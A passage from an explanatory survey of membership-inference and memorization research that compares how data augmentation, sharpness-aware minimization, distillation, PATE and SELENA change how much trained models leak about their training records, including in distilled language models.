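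A second experiment used a recipe that can reach 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but trained on only part of the dataset. The recipe combined random flips, random shifts of up to four pixels, cutout (masking out a patch of the image) and weight decay. An attacker who queried 1,000 random variants of each image matched or beat the probability attack. This is weaker evidence against the overfitting account, because the recipe used all four regularizers at once and raised training accuracy more than test accuracy, and the crude rule also became more successful.

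### Treating the variants as a set

*How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (Yu et al., 2020) derives the best possible membership test for a model trained on augmented data. Based on this result, the paper classifies the whole set of an image's variants instead of a single image.

The set of a model's losses on an image's variants can reveal more than their average. Suppose the losses are 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06 on four variants of a training image, and 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.17 on four variants of an unseen image. Both averages are 0.05, but the losses are similar across the training image's variants, while one variant of the unseen image has a much higher loss than the rest. Since the order of the queries means nothing, the attack has to use features that don't depend on that order.

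On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network (an image classifier with unusually broad layers) trained with augmentation reached 95.2% accuracy on unseen images. The attack was right 70.1% of the time against this model, compared with 62.9% without augmentation. Augmentation can therefore increase leakage from an accurate model as well as from the weak models that Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained on 2,500 images.

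### Evidence that augmentation protects

*Membership-Doctor* reaches a more favorable conclusion. It compares no augmentation with simple augmentation (random crops and flips) and with random augmentation, which applies two random transformations from a larger list to each image. Its attacker queries the target model with ten randomly cropped and flipped copies of a record, takes the three highest probabilities from each answer, and gives all 30 to a classifier. The shadow model is trained with the same augmentation as the target.

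The table shows results on CIFAR-10. Both attack columns give the share of correct guesses on a balanced pool, averaged over four network designs.

| Training | Accuracy on unseen images | Best of nine standard attacks | Attack with ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 69.3% | 82.8% | not tested |
| Simple augmentation | 84.1% | 66.9% | 67.8% |
| Random augmentation | 85.2% | 59.9% | 56.9% |

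On CIFAR-100, a standard attack was right 97.5% of the time against models trained without augmentation. The attack with ten variants was right 89.3% of the time against models trained with simple augmentation and 71.0% of the time against models trained with random augmentation.

The models trained without augmentation were badly overfitted, so augmentation had plenty of room to help. The figures for random augmentation are probably too low as well. The attacker queried only crops and flips, even when the target model had trained on other distortions. On CIFAR-10, this attack did worse than the best standard one.

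Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) report the largest reductions in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*. They trained networks of the same design, each on 30,000 CIFAR images, and ran the likelihood-ratio attack on them. The last column shows the share of training images the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Augmentation | Training accuracy | Accuracy on unseen images | Images identified |
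|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.55% | 19.56% |
| Cutout | 99.2% | 76.49% | 9.95% |
| Flips | 98.75% | 72.59% | 4.52% |
| A set of transformations designed for CIFAR | 99.4% | 80.75% | 2.91% |
| Crops | 95.75% | 84.26% | 0.73% |
| Crops and cutout | 96.81% | 85.29% | 0.63% |
| All of these | 94.94% | 89.15% | 0.18% |

Combining all the augmentations cut the attack's success about 109-fold and raised accuracy by more than 12 points. Crops alone account for most of the reduction. Cutout halved the attack's success when used alone but barely changed it when added to crops. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that masking a patch makes little difference in a model already trained with crops and flips. Flips cut the attack's success by three quarters, even though they made the model less accurate.

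A developer who already trains well is unlikely to see a hundredfold reduction. Rahmani and colleagues compare their 0.18% with the 8.4% that Carlini and colleagues reported for an earlier model, but that model was about 92% accurate on unseen images, three percentage points higher than theirs. Jebreel and Sánchez started from a well-tuned recipe and cut exposure only about threefold with heavier augmentation.

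Rahmani and colleagues also attacked more than 1,000 models trained on the same data. The generalization gap predicted the attack's success much better than accuracy on unseen images did. Exposure varied up to a hundredfold among models with the same accuracy, but only up to tenfold among models with the same gap. Carlini and colleagues had found that more accurate models were easier to attack, but Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the earlier comparison mixed models trained on different images, some easier to identify than others.

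These results support the overfitting account, at least for an attacker who doesn't query variants, since the paper describes no such queries. This limit matters because Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that querying variants became more effective as the gap narrowed.

### Why the results disagree

The number of variants of each image probably explains much of the disagreement. At a shift of five pixels, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained their networks on the same 21 copies of each image in every pass, so the networks could memorize the copies much like 21 separate images. The simple augmentation in *Membership-Doctor* pads each image by four pixels on every side before cropping, which allows 81 positions, or 162 versions with flips. In 100 passes, a network trains on any one version less than once on average. Random augmentation adds many more versions, leaving fewer exact copies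 to memorize.

Knowing the target's augmentation can also help an attacker, but not always. Rahmani and colleagues trained the shadow models with the target's own augmentation. This made the attack up to five times as successful when the target used only the set of transformations designed for CIFAR, but weaker when the target combined all the methods. They suggest that heavy augmentation hides which images are intrinsically hard, a signal the attack relies on. They conclude that knowing the training recipe doesn't help the attacker in that case, but they tested only one way of using it. An attacker could also use the recipe to choose which variants to query.

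*Membership-Doctor* and Choquette-Choo and colleagues query variants but report average accuracy. Rahmani and colleagues report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate but don't describe querying variants. These experiments therefore don't show how many individuals a well-augmented model would expose to an attacker who queries matching variants.

Protection also depends on the strength of the augmentation. A developer who tunes the strength for accuracy stops at the value with the best test score, but further protection requires stronger augmentation. This may be why Kaya and Dumitras saw no reduction in risk from such tuning.

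Kaya and Dumitras also likened heavy augmentation to shorter training, using a measure called loss-rank correlation, but Rahmani and colleagues found that the two are not interchangeable. When they stopped their unaugmented network early, at 86% training accuracy, the share of images identified fell to 0.16%, but accuracy on unseen images fell to 68.3%. Combining all the augmentations gave almost the same protection with 89.15% accuracy on unseen images.

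### What sharpness-aware minimization does

Ordinary training minimizes the loss at the current parameters, so it can reach a sharp solution, where a small change to the parameters raises the loss steeply. Sharpness-aware minimization instead minimizes the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the current parameters. This favors flat solutions, where nearby parameters also have a low loss.

Suppose one set of parameters has a loss of 0.01, but a nearby set has a loss of 0.60. Another set has a loss of 0.03, and no set near it has a loss above 0.05. Ordinary training favors the first set, and sharpness-aware minimization favors the second.

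Finding the worst nearby point exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, at the current parameters.
2. Move the parameters a distance ρ in that direction.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original parameters and use the second gradient to update them.

This takes roughly twice as much computation per step as ordinary training, but it often makes models more accurate on unseen data.

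### More accurate and easier to attack

Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) compared sharpness-aware minimization with stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training method, in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*. For each dataset and method, they trained 256 models on random halves of the data and ran the likelihood-ratio attack. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for sharpness-aware minimization.

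| Dataset | Accuracy on unseen data | Records identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% → 93.1% | 8.8% → 12.5% | 73.0% → 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% → 69.1% | 27.0% → 31.0% | 92.6% → 93.7% |
| Purchase-100 | 76.5% → 77.4% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 68.9% → 70.2% |
| Texas-100 | 46.9% → 49.2% | 6.9% → 8.2% | 80.8% → 81.6% |

Accuracy and leakage rose together on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy rose by 0.8 points and the share of training images identified rose by 42%. On a medical dataset of eye photographs, the model's accuracy rose from 73.7% to 75.4%, while the accuracy of the best simple attack rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increases in leakage are much smaller than the reductions that heavy augmentation achieved. The tables give no error bars, so the small differences on Purchase-100 are less certain than those on CIFAR.

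Kim and colleagues repeated the simpler attacks with two other network designs and two variants of sharpness-aware minimization, and found the same pattern. They also built an optimizer that looks for sharp solutions. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the model's accuracy from 80.3% to 76.1% and the accuracy of a confidence-based attack from 77.2% to 59.7%. This fits the idea that flatness increases leakage, but they tuned that optimizer until it differed clearly from the others in accuracy and sharpness. The leakage could also have fallen because the model fitted the training data less closely. All these checks come from the team that first reported the effect, so replication by another group would add more evidence than testing another variant.

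### Rare examples and steadier predictions

Kim and colleagues offer two linked explanations. One concerns memorization scores, which measure how much more likely a model is to classify a record correctly when that record was in its training set. With sharpness-aware minimization, fewer CIFAR-100 images scored near zero and more scored in the middle of the range. The tiger photographs that it memorized more than ordinary training did were mostly clear pictures of unusual scenes, such as a tiger in water or a close-up of a head. Photographs that both methods memorized strongly were often odd in some individual way.

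Memorizing an unusual but clear example can help with similar images later. Kim and colleagues grouped test images by whether the model's answer depended on many training images or on a few. Most of the accuracy gain from sharpness-aware minimization came from the images that depended on a few, while ordinary training was very slightly better on the most typical images. They computed the scores for sharpness-aware minimization themselves but took those for ordinary training from an earlier study, so other differences between the two sets of training runs could have contributed to these results.

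Their other explanation is that sharpness-aware minimization produced fewer false alarms for an attacker. Ordinary training more often produced extreme confidence on unseen images, whether the answer was right or wrong, and an attacker who looks for high confidence mistakes those images for members of the training set.

Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression with many more parameters than training records. In their model, ordinary training and sharpness-aware minimization both fit the training labels exactly. Among all the exact fits, ordinary training chooses the weights θ with the smallest θᵀθ, the sum of their squares. Sharpness-aware minimization chooses the weights with the smallest θᵀ(I + ηΣ)θ, where I is the identity matrix, Σ describes how the features vary together and η is a small positive number. The extra term penalizes weights most in the directions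 where the data vary most, because changing the weights there changes the loss most.

Both solutions reproduce the training labels, so their outputs on training records are the same. On unseen records, the second solution's outputs have a smaller variance if η is small enough. Suppose that the outputs are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 for members, and that the attacker labels a record a member if its output is more than 1.5 away from zero. The true-positive rate is about 45%. If sharpness-aware minimization reduces the standard deviation for non-members from 1 to 0.8, the false-positive rate falls from about 13% to 6%, so the attack becomes more accurate even though the outputs on members are unchanged.

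The theorem has the same limitation as the ridge regression result of Tan, Mason and colleagues, in that its attacker doesn't use the record's label. An attacker with the label could identify every member under either method, so the proof can't explain the likelihood-ratio results, where the attacker knows the label. The proof also replaces the training procedure with a formula for where training ends up, which deep networks may not follow.

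## Does distillation protect the data the teacher was trained on?

With weight decay, dropout or augmentation, the released model still trains directly on the private records. Distillation can avoid this. A developer trains one model, the teacher, on the private data and uses it to label other data. A second model, the student, trains on the labeled data, and the developer releases only the student.

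### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used distillation to transfer what a large model, or a group of models, had learned to a smaller model that costs less to run. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on its own dataset, the teacher set.
2. Collect inputs for the student, the student set. These need no labels, and they can be new data or the teacher set again.
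3. Run the teacher on each of these inputs, divide its logits by the temperature and apply the softmax function. The resulting probabilities are called soft labels.
4. Train the student to reproduce the soft labels, dividing its own logits by the same temperature. After training, set the temperature back to 1.

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1, and 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20 at a temperature of 4. The higher temperature gives the wrong classes more weight in the student's training. The relative sizes of their probabilities are useful because they show which classes the teacher treats as similar.

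Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It made 146 errors when it trained on ordinary labels and 74 when it imitated a larger network, which made 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they adjusted one parameter, the student's built-in bias against answering "3", it classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's outputs on other digits. A teacher's outputs might also convey something about a single record missing from the student's data.

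### Why it looked like a privacy barrier

Distillation has been proposed as a defense because a student can't memorize records it never trains on. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2019) first proposed distillation alone as a defense in *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*. Their student has the same architecture as the teacher and trains on separate, unlabeled data. When they have enough of this data, they keep the inputs on which the teacher's predictions have the lowest entropy, meaning the teacher is most confident. They argue that no single training record has much effect on the teacher's predictions for these inputs. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, students trained on higher-entropy inputs were more accurate but easier to attack.

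The table shows results against an attacker who can read the model's parameters and already knows half of the training records.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy on unseen data, ordinary → distilled | Attack accuracy, ordinary → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, fully connected | 76.0% → 74.1% | 77.1% → 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-19 | 65.5% → 65.3% | 82.3% → 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.5% → 65.0% | 77.9% → 51.3% |

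These are averages over all records, so they could hide a few records that the student still exposes.

### What the data-processing inequality guarantees

Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a signal can't add information about its source. Let D be the teacher set, A the teacher's answers on the student set, and S the student. If S depends on D only through A, then I(D; S) ≤ I(D; A), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

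The same result holds for membership inference. Anyone who holds the teacher could label the same inputs, train a student and attack it, with the same true-positive and false-positive rates as an attack on the original student. The best attack on the teacher is therefore at least as good as the best attack on the student. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, prove a general version that holds at every false-positive rate, not just on average.

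The inequality guarantees only that a student leaks no more than its teacher, and the student may leak exactly as much. It also requires that the teacher set influence the student only through the teacher. This condition fails when both models train on the same records, as they often do when the purpose is compression or accuracy. The student then trains on the private inputs, and often on their true labels, because Hinton and colleagues found that adding a small term for the true labels helps. The condition also fails when a developer without spare data trains an image generator on the private records and uses its output as the student set, an option that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested. Private information can then reach the student through the generator.

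### Many records get almost no protection

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested how far below the ceiling students fall. They considered three situations:

- Private teacher: the teacher set is sensitive, and the attacker knows the student set.
- Private student: the student set is sensitive, and the attacker knows the teacher set. An example is a company that uses a public model to label confidential documents.
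- Self-distillation: the teacher and the student train on the same sensitive records.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, Purchase-100, the Texas-100 hospital stay data, and WikiText103, a text collection on which they trained small language models. For CIFAR-10, they first removed 5,275 near-duplicate images, then gave 30,000 images to the teacher and 14,725 to the student.

They adapted the likelihood-ratio attack to a private teacher in two ways. The "transfer" version trains some shadow teachers with a record and others without it, learns how their outputs differ, and applies the same test to the student. The "end-to-end" version distills each shadow teacher into a shadow student and learns the difference from the shadow students' outputs instead. This version needs the student set, but it accounts for what distillation changes.

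Jagielski and colleagues ran each attack with 100 shadow models against more than 1,000 models, so they could calculate, for each record, how often the attack was right about whether the record was in the teacher set. Distillation reduced this accuracy on average, but for 5% of records it fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on Purchase-100 and 4 on Texas-100. Each record's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so some of these differences are within the noise.

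A small fall matters little for a record that the teacher barely exposed. However, the records that were easiest to identify from the teacher also tended to be the easiest to identify from the student, so average protection is a poor guide for the people most at risk. Language models also leak training data through distillation. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that none of the techniques it tested protected the teacher's private data. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) identified training records whose reference answers only the teacher had received, with a mean AUC of 0.875.

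### How a parrot shows up in pictures of other things

Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack to find out how membership information reaches the student. The attacker has only the teacher's outputs on the student set and never queries any model on the target record.

1. Train shadow teachers, half of them with the target record and half without. The main experiments used 4,000.
2. Run each shadow teacher on every input in the student set. Note the logit for the target record's class, whatever the input shows.
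3. For each input, fit an "in" curve and an "out" curve to these logits, as in the ordinary likelihood-ratio attack.
4. Keep the ten inputs for which the averages of the two curves are furthest apart.
5. Look up the real teacher's outputs on those ten inputs, calculate the likelihood ratio for each, and multiply the ten ratios.

One target was a photograph of a red parrot, labeled "bird". Only two of the ten most informative images showed birds. The other eight showed objects of similar red hues, which a teacher trained on the parrot rated as slightly more bird-like. The attack used the outputs on these ten images to infer whether the parrot was in the teacher's training data, and was right 73% of the time.

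Multiplying the ratios combines many weak clues. If each of the ten images made membership 1.2 times as likely, the product would be about 6.2. This overstates the evidence because the ten outputs come from the same teacher and aren't independent, but the product still works as a score for ranking records.

The attack did better than guessing only with both the choice of logit and the selection of ten images. With both, it identified 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 teacher's records at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. That is ten times better than guessing but still a very small share, so the parrot is an unusually exposed record. Some records in Texas-100 and the other datasets were nearly as exposed through these indirect outputs as through the teacher itself.

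The end-to-end attack on the student did better than the indirect attack, even though the student's only information about the teacher set came from the same outputs. The indirect attack therefore missed some of the information in those outputs. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which compares the best possible attacks. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training a student makes the missed information easier to find, because the student interpolates between the inputs it trains on. An attacker can then query the student on the parrot itself.

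### Similarity, poisoning and temperature

Leakage grows when the teacher's and student's datasets resemble each other. When Jagielski and colleagues put the near-duplicates back into CIFAR-10, the indirect attack became much more accurate on teacher records that had a near-copy in the student set. The teacher's outputs on a record and its near-copy are almost the same. Removing duplicates across the two sets is worthwhile, but the parrot experiment shows that it isn't enough.

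An attacker who can tamper with the teacher set can make other people's records easier to identify. Jagielski and colleagues did this with a known method, inserting records with deliberately wrong labels. Attacks on the teacher became more accurate, and attacks that used the teacher's outputs on the student set improved correspondingly, so distillation neither blocked the effect of the tampering nor made it worse.

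Temperature had a smaller effect. Lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the end-to-end attack's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate by a factor of about four, with little change in accuracy. At a temperature of 0.1, logits of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of almost exactly 1, 0 and 0, so the soft labels contain little information beyond the teacher's top answer.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had found the opposite, that higher temperatures reduce leakage. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that this was because the students in that earlier study also became less accurate at temperatures of up to 10. Kaya and colleagues found that distillation strongly protected CIFAR-100 models, but they used temperatures of 50 and 100, far outside the range that Jagielski and colleagues tested. Raising the temperature doesn't protect against an attacker who has the teacher's soft labels, because multiplying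 the logarithms of those labels by the temperature recovers the differences between the original logits.

### Distillation does not protect the student's data

In the private-student case, the student trains directly on the sensitive records, so the attacker's only obstacle is incomplete knowledge of the teacher. Jagielski and colleagues tested attackers who knew the exact teacher, knew it was one of a few candidates, or had to train a substitute on similar data. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less, but even with a substitute teacher it identified up to 1% of the student's CIFAR-10 records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate for guessing.

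In self-distillation, the student's loss is often a weighted average of two terms, one for matching the teacher's outputs and one for matching the true labels. The attack did better as the teacher's outputs were given more weight, probably because the second round of training reinforces what the teacher memorized. The effect was small, and Li and colleagues found in their comparison of regularizers that distillation weakened the likelihood-ratio attack on both CIFAR datasets. Whether distillation strengthens or weakens attacks may therefore depend on how the models are trained.

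### PATE: the guarantee comes from noise

Some defenses combine distillation with other protections. The best known is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. It works as follows:

1. Split the private data into parts that don't overlap, and train one teacher on each. Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers.
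2. Show the teachers a public, unlabeled example and count how many choose each class.
3. Add random noise to each count, and output only the class with the highest noisy count.
4. Repeat this for a fixed number of examples, and train the student on the resulting labels and on further unlabeled public data.

The private data is split among the teachers, so each record affects only one teacher and can change at most one vote. If 180 teachers read a digit as a 7 and 70 read it as a 1, one vote makes no difference. If the vote is tied at 125 to 125, changing a single vote decides the result, and without noise the label could reveal that a particular record was present. With noise, either label is possible whether or not the record was there. Together, the noise and the one-vote limit provide differential privacy.

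The amount of noise determines the privacy budget ε. In PATE's original form, noise with a typical size of 20 votes gives a budget of 0.1 for each label. Distillation limits the total because the teachers stop answering once the student has its labels. The data-processing argument extends the guarantee to the student, even if an attacker can read the student's parameters.

On MNIST, a student trained with 100 labels reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for a model trained without privacy. Its total privacy budget is about 5.8 under standard accounting and 2.04 under a finer analysis that counts less privacy loss when the teachers agree strongly, both with an extra failure probability of 0.00001. At a budget of 2.04, no attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify more than about 0.77% of the records. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the student needed 1,000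 labels to reach 90.7% accuracy, at a budget of 8.19. The bound at the same false-positive rate is then above 100%, so it gives no guarantee, although the student may leak much less than the bound allows.

The privacy budget from the finer analysis depends on how the teachers voted, and therefore on the private data, so publishing the exact budget also reveals a little about that data. Papernot and colleagues did not add the noise needed to hide this.

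Splitting the data also leaves each teacher with little to learn from. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained 25 PATE teachers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, the student reached only 55.7% accuracy at a privacy budget of 183.5, compared with 76.8% for their own method, which has no formal guarantee. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) reduced the budget needed by using Gaussian noise and giving no label when the teachers disagree, since those labels use the most budget and are the most likely to be wrong. This version achieved a budget below 1 on a character-recognition task with 150 classes.

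Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) attacked PATE's voting step in *Auditing Private Prediction* to measure how much it leaks in practice. An attacker who could plant a record and repeat the same query learned much more than one limited to ordinary queries. The attack with ordinary queries is closer to what a released student exposes, because the developer chooses the queries used to train the student.

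### SELENA: teachers that never trained on the record

*Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) presents SELENA, a defense that needs no public data and adds no noise. It trains 25 sub-models and leaves each record out of ten of them, chosen at random. Each sub-model therefore trains on about 60% of the data, far more than a PATE teacher does. To label a training record, SELENA averages the outputs of the ten sub-models that didn't train on it.

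A smaller version has five sub-models and leaves each record out of the training data of two. If sub-models 1, 2 and 3 train on record A, sub-models 4 and 5 label it. If sub-models 1, 4 and 5 train on record B, sub-models 2 and 3 label it. For an input outside the training set, the method picks a training record at random and uses the pair that labels that record. Tang and colleagues prove that an attacker who makes one query on the exact record can do no better than guess, because the sub-models that answer never trained on it.

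This group of models would be unsafe to release. An attacker could change a training record slightly, so that the system no longer recognizes it and may answer with sub-models that trained on it. An attacker could also repeat a query and check whether the answer varies, because only training records always get the same answer. The developer therefore labels each training record once, trains a new student on the same records with these soft labels, and discards the sub-models.

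The table shows the result against the most accurate of several attacks, including some designed for SELENA.

| Dataset | Accuracy on unseen data, ordinary → SELENA | Best attack's accuracy, ordinary → SELENA |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 83.2% → 79.3% | 67.3% → 54.3% |
| Texas-100 | 52.3% → 52.6% | 66.0% → 55.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% → 74.6% | 74.8% → 58.3% |

The student trains on the private inputs, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit its leakage to that of the sub-models. The protection comes from the labels, because a student that fits them perfectly still treats a training record as a model trained without it would. On Purchase-100, the student classified 82.7% of its training records correctly, which is close to its accuracy on unseen data. The ordinary model's training accuracy was 99.98%.

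The proof for the student covers only single direct queries and assumes stable training. Tang and colleagues note that no such guarantee is possible against several queries on some datasets, such as those in which similar records have different labels. Suppose two patients have nearly identical records but different diagnoses. The first patient's record doesn't affect its own soft label, but on average six of the ten sub-models that label the second patient's record were trained on the first patient's. An attacker who queries the student about the second patient might therefore learn something about the first, much as the parrot's membership showed in the teacher's outputs on other red images.

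## Do distilled language models memorize less than ordinary ones?

A distilled classifier can reveal whether a record was in its teacher's training set. A distilled language model might also reproduce the record itself. Recent studies seem to conflict on whether distillation makes this more or less likely, mainly because they compare the student with different models and use different distillation methods.

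The students described so far learned to match the teacher's probabilities, which is called soft distillation. In hard distillation, the student instead trains on text the teacher generates, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Hard distillation works even when the teacher is a commercial service that returns only text.

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared a distilled student with a model of the same size trained on the same texts in the ordinary way. The student memorized fewer than half as many of the texts. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) made a similar comparison for translation models and found the student memorized more. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* tested students that never trained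 on the private records. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) tested models that developers had already released. Lu and colleagues studied a newer method, in which the student trains on its own answers.

| Study | Records at risk | What the student trains on | Compared with | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar and colleagues | Texts in both training sets | The same texts, with the teacher's probabilities | Same-size model, ordinary fine-tuning | Extraction | 0.07% of texts memorized, against 0.17% |
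| Dankers and Raunak | The teacher's sentence pairs | The same source sentences, with the teacher's translations | Same-size model trained on the original translations | Extraction from part of the source sentence | 57% more than the comparison model |
| *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* | The teacher's records | Separate records | The teacher, and guessing | Membership inference and extraction | AUC of 0.64 to 0.83 for membership |
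| Cui and colleagues | The teacher's pretraining data | Varies | The teacher | Membership inference | No consistent difference |
| Lu and colleagues | Problems with reference answers | Its own answers to the problems | Guessing, and other attacks | Membership inference | Mean AUC of 0.875 |

Only the first two studies compare distillation with ordinary training of a model of the same size, which is the comparison a developer needs when choosing between the two methods.

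### Less memorization after soft distillation

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on one million texts from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. They then distilled this teacher into a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia student, using the same texts and a temperature of 2. As a baseline, they fine-tuned another copy of the small model on the texts with the ordinary loss. They counted a text as memorized if a model, given the text's first 50 tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, produced the next 50 exactly.

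They repeated the experiment with another dataset and two other model families, OLMo 2 and Alibaba's Qwen-3. The table shows the share of texts that each model memorized.

| Models and data | Teacher | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, FineWeb | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, WikiText | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| OLMo 2, FineWeb | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, FineWeb | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

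The students also predicted unseen text better than the baselines, so here distillation acted as a regularizer that reduced memorization. The improvement in prediction varied widely. On FineWeb, the OLMo 2 student closed almost 90% of the gap in loss between the baseline and the teacher, but the Pythia student closed only about a sixth.

The student also memorized less when Borkar and colleagues counted near matches, with 502 compared with 1,104 for the Pythia baseline. In an early test on pretraining data, a student with 2.8 billion parameters memorized 0.06% of texts even though it trained on them five times. The ordinary model of the same size trained on them once and memorized 0.27%.

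The Pythia student mostly memorized text that compresses well and is easy to predict. The teacher and the baseline had both also memorized 676 of the 706 texts it memorized. A classifier could identify such texts before distillation from their compressed size and the teacher's perplexity. At the accuracy that Borkar and colleagues report, a developer who used the classifier to filter the full million texts would catch nearly all of the 706 and discard about 2,000 others, a negligible loss. When the researchers removed the 706 texts and distilled again, the new student memorized only four.

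The more worrying case is a text that only the large teacher could memorize. For Pythia on FineWeb, there were 1,955 such texts, and the student reproduced 18, just under 1%. Those 18 made up 2.5% of everything the student memorized. For the Qwen-3 student, the share was 27%, or roughly 700 texts. That is still a small fraction of what the Qwen-3 teacher had memorized, but a student that reproduces 700 texts because of its teacher can expose many people.

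### Forced memorization

Borkar and colleagues call their explanation "forced memorization". Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model only to raise the probability of the actual next token. If that token is a surname that a small model can't predict, training keeps raising its probability until the model has memorized it. In soft distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's whole distribution. A student that can't reproduce the teacher's certainty can end up with a flatter distribution, and it then fails to recite the text.

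Their evidence comes from 696 texts that the teacher and the baseline memorized but the student did not. For each text, they measured the probability each model gave the last 50 tokens and how spread out its probabilities were. The teacher gave the correct tokens high probabilities, and its probabilities were rarely spread out. The baseline also gave the correct tokens high probabilities, but the rest of its probability was much more spread out. The student's probabilities were about as spread out as the baseline's, but it gave the correct tokens low probabilities.

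These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it, because they describe the finished models. The argument also has a gap when the teacher is almost certain of the next token, because its soft label is then nearly the same as an ordinary label and should push the student almost as hard.

The temperature may fill part of this gap. Suppose the teacher gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 evenly among 1,000 tokens. At a temperature of 2, the correct token's share of the soft label falls to about 0.24, so the other tokens make up most of the training target. The student could still recover the original probabilities by matching the soft label exactly, but a small model may lack the capacity to do so.

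The same paper's results for hard distillation are harder to explain this way. A hard-distilled student trains with cross-entropy on a single correct token, just as the baseline does, yet it also memorized only 0.07% of the texts. This is partly because the student trained on the teacher's continuations of each text's first 50 tokens, and these usually differed from the real text. But for the 3,327 texts that the teacher had memorized, the continuation began with the real next 50 tokens. The baseline memorized 1,372 of these texts and the hard-distilled student only 723, although both trained on the same tokens with the same loss. Something other than the loss must therefore also reduce memorization.

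### When the teacher writes the training text

Hard distillation passed on more of what only the teacher had memorized. The student reproduced 50 of the 1,955 texts, compared with 18 after soft distillation. Hard distillation passes on these texts because the student trains on the teacher's outputs, including any private text the teacher reproduces. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) raises the same concern about developers who train on the outputs of a competitor's model.

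In translation, the teacher's outputs contain far more of the original data. Dankers and Raunak trained teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs in five translation directions among English, German, Polish and French. Each teacher translated every source sentence in its training set, always choosing the most probable next token. They then trained a smaller student on these translations and a baseline of the same size as the student on the original ones.

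They measured memorization in two ways. The first was the replication rate, the share of training sentences for which a model's translation exactly matches the original reference translation. This rate was 3.4% higher in relative terms for students than for baselines. That is weak evidence of memorization, because the students were better translators than the baselines, and a good translator often produces the reference translation of a simple sentence without having memorized it.

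A more telling measure, extractive memorization, counts the exact matches for which the model gives the full translation after receiving at most 75% of the source sentence. For example, one model turned the Polish for "Representation of Trinidad and Tobago" into "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" before the source had mentioned football. Among exact matches, extractive memorization was 57% more common in students than in baselines. The English-to-German student had about 22,000 such cases, the baseline about 12,000 and the teacher about 36,000, so the student memorized less than its teacher but more than the baseline.

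The students reached these totals even though the teachers' translations matched only 18.4% of the originals on average, while the baselines trained on all of the originals. The Pythia teacher of Borkar and colleagues reproduced only 0.33% of its texts under their test. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, because the more often a teacher reproduces its training data, the more of that data a hard-distilled student trains on.

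The way the teacher generates its translations also affects memorization. When Dankers and Raunak let the teacher compare several candidate translations before choosing one, extractive memorization fell slightly below the baseline for models translating between English and German, but stayed above it for French to German. They also tried fine-tuning the teacher before it produced the student's training data, using 200 steps on pairs that it already translated confidently and almost exactly. This reduced the students' extractive memorization by an average of 24%, but the effect varied so much between languages that it may not be reliable.

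The students also memorized things that were not in the original translations. For example, a teacher translated a sentence that ended in the name of a website, and its student learned to add that name when given only the start of the sentence. Such cases made up 59% of the students' extractive memorization. They are still a privacy problem, because the website's name came from a source sentence in the original data. Every student in this experiment trained directly on those source sentences, so distillation withheld only the original translations.

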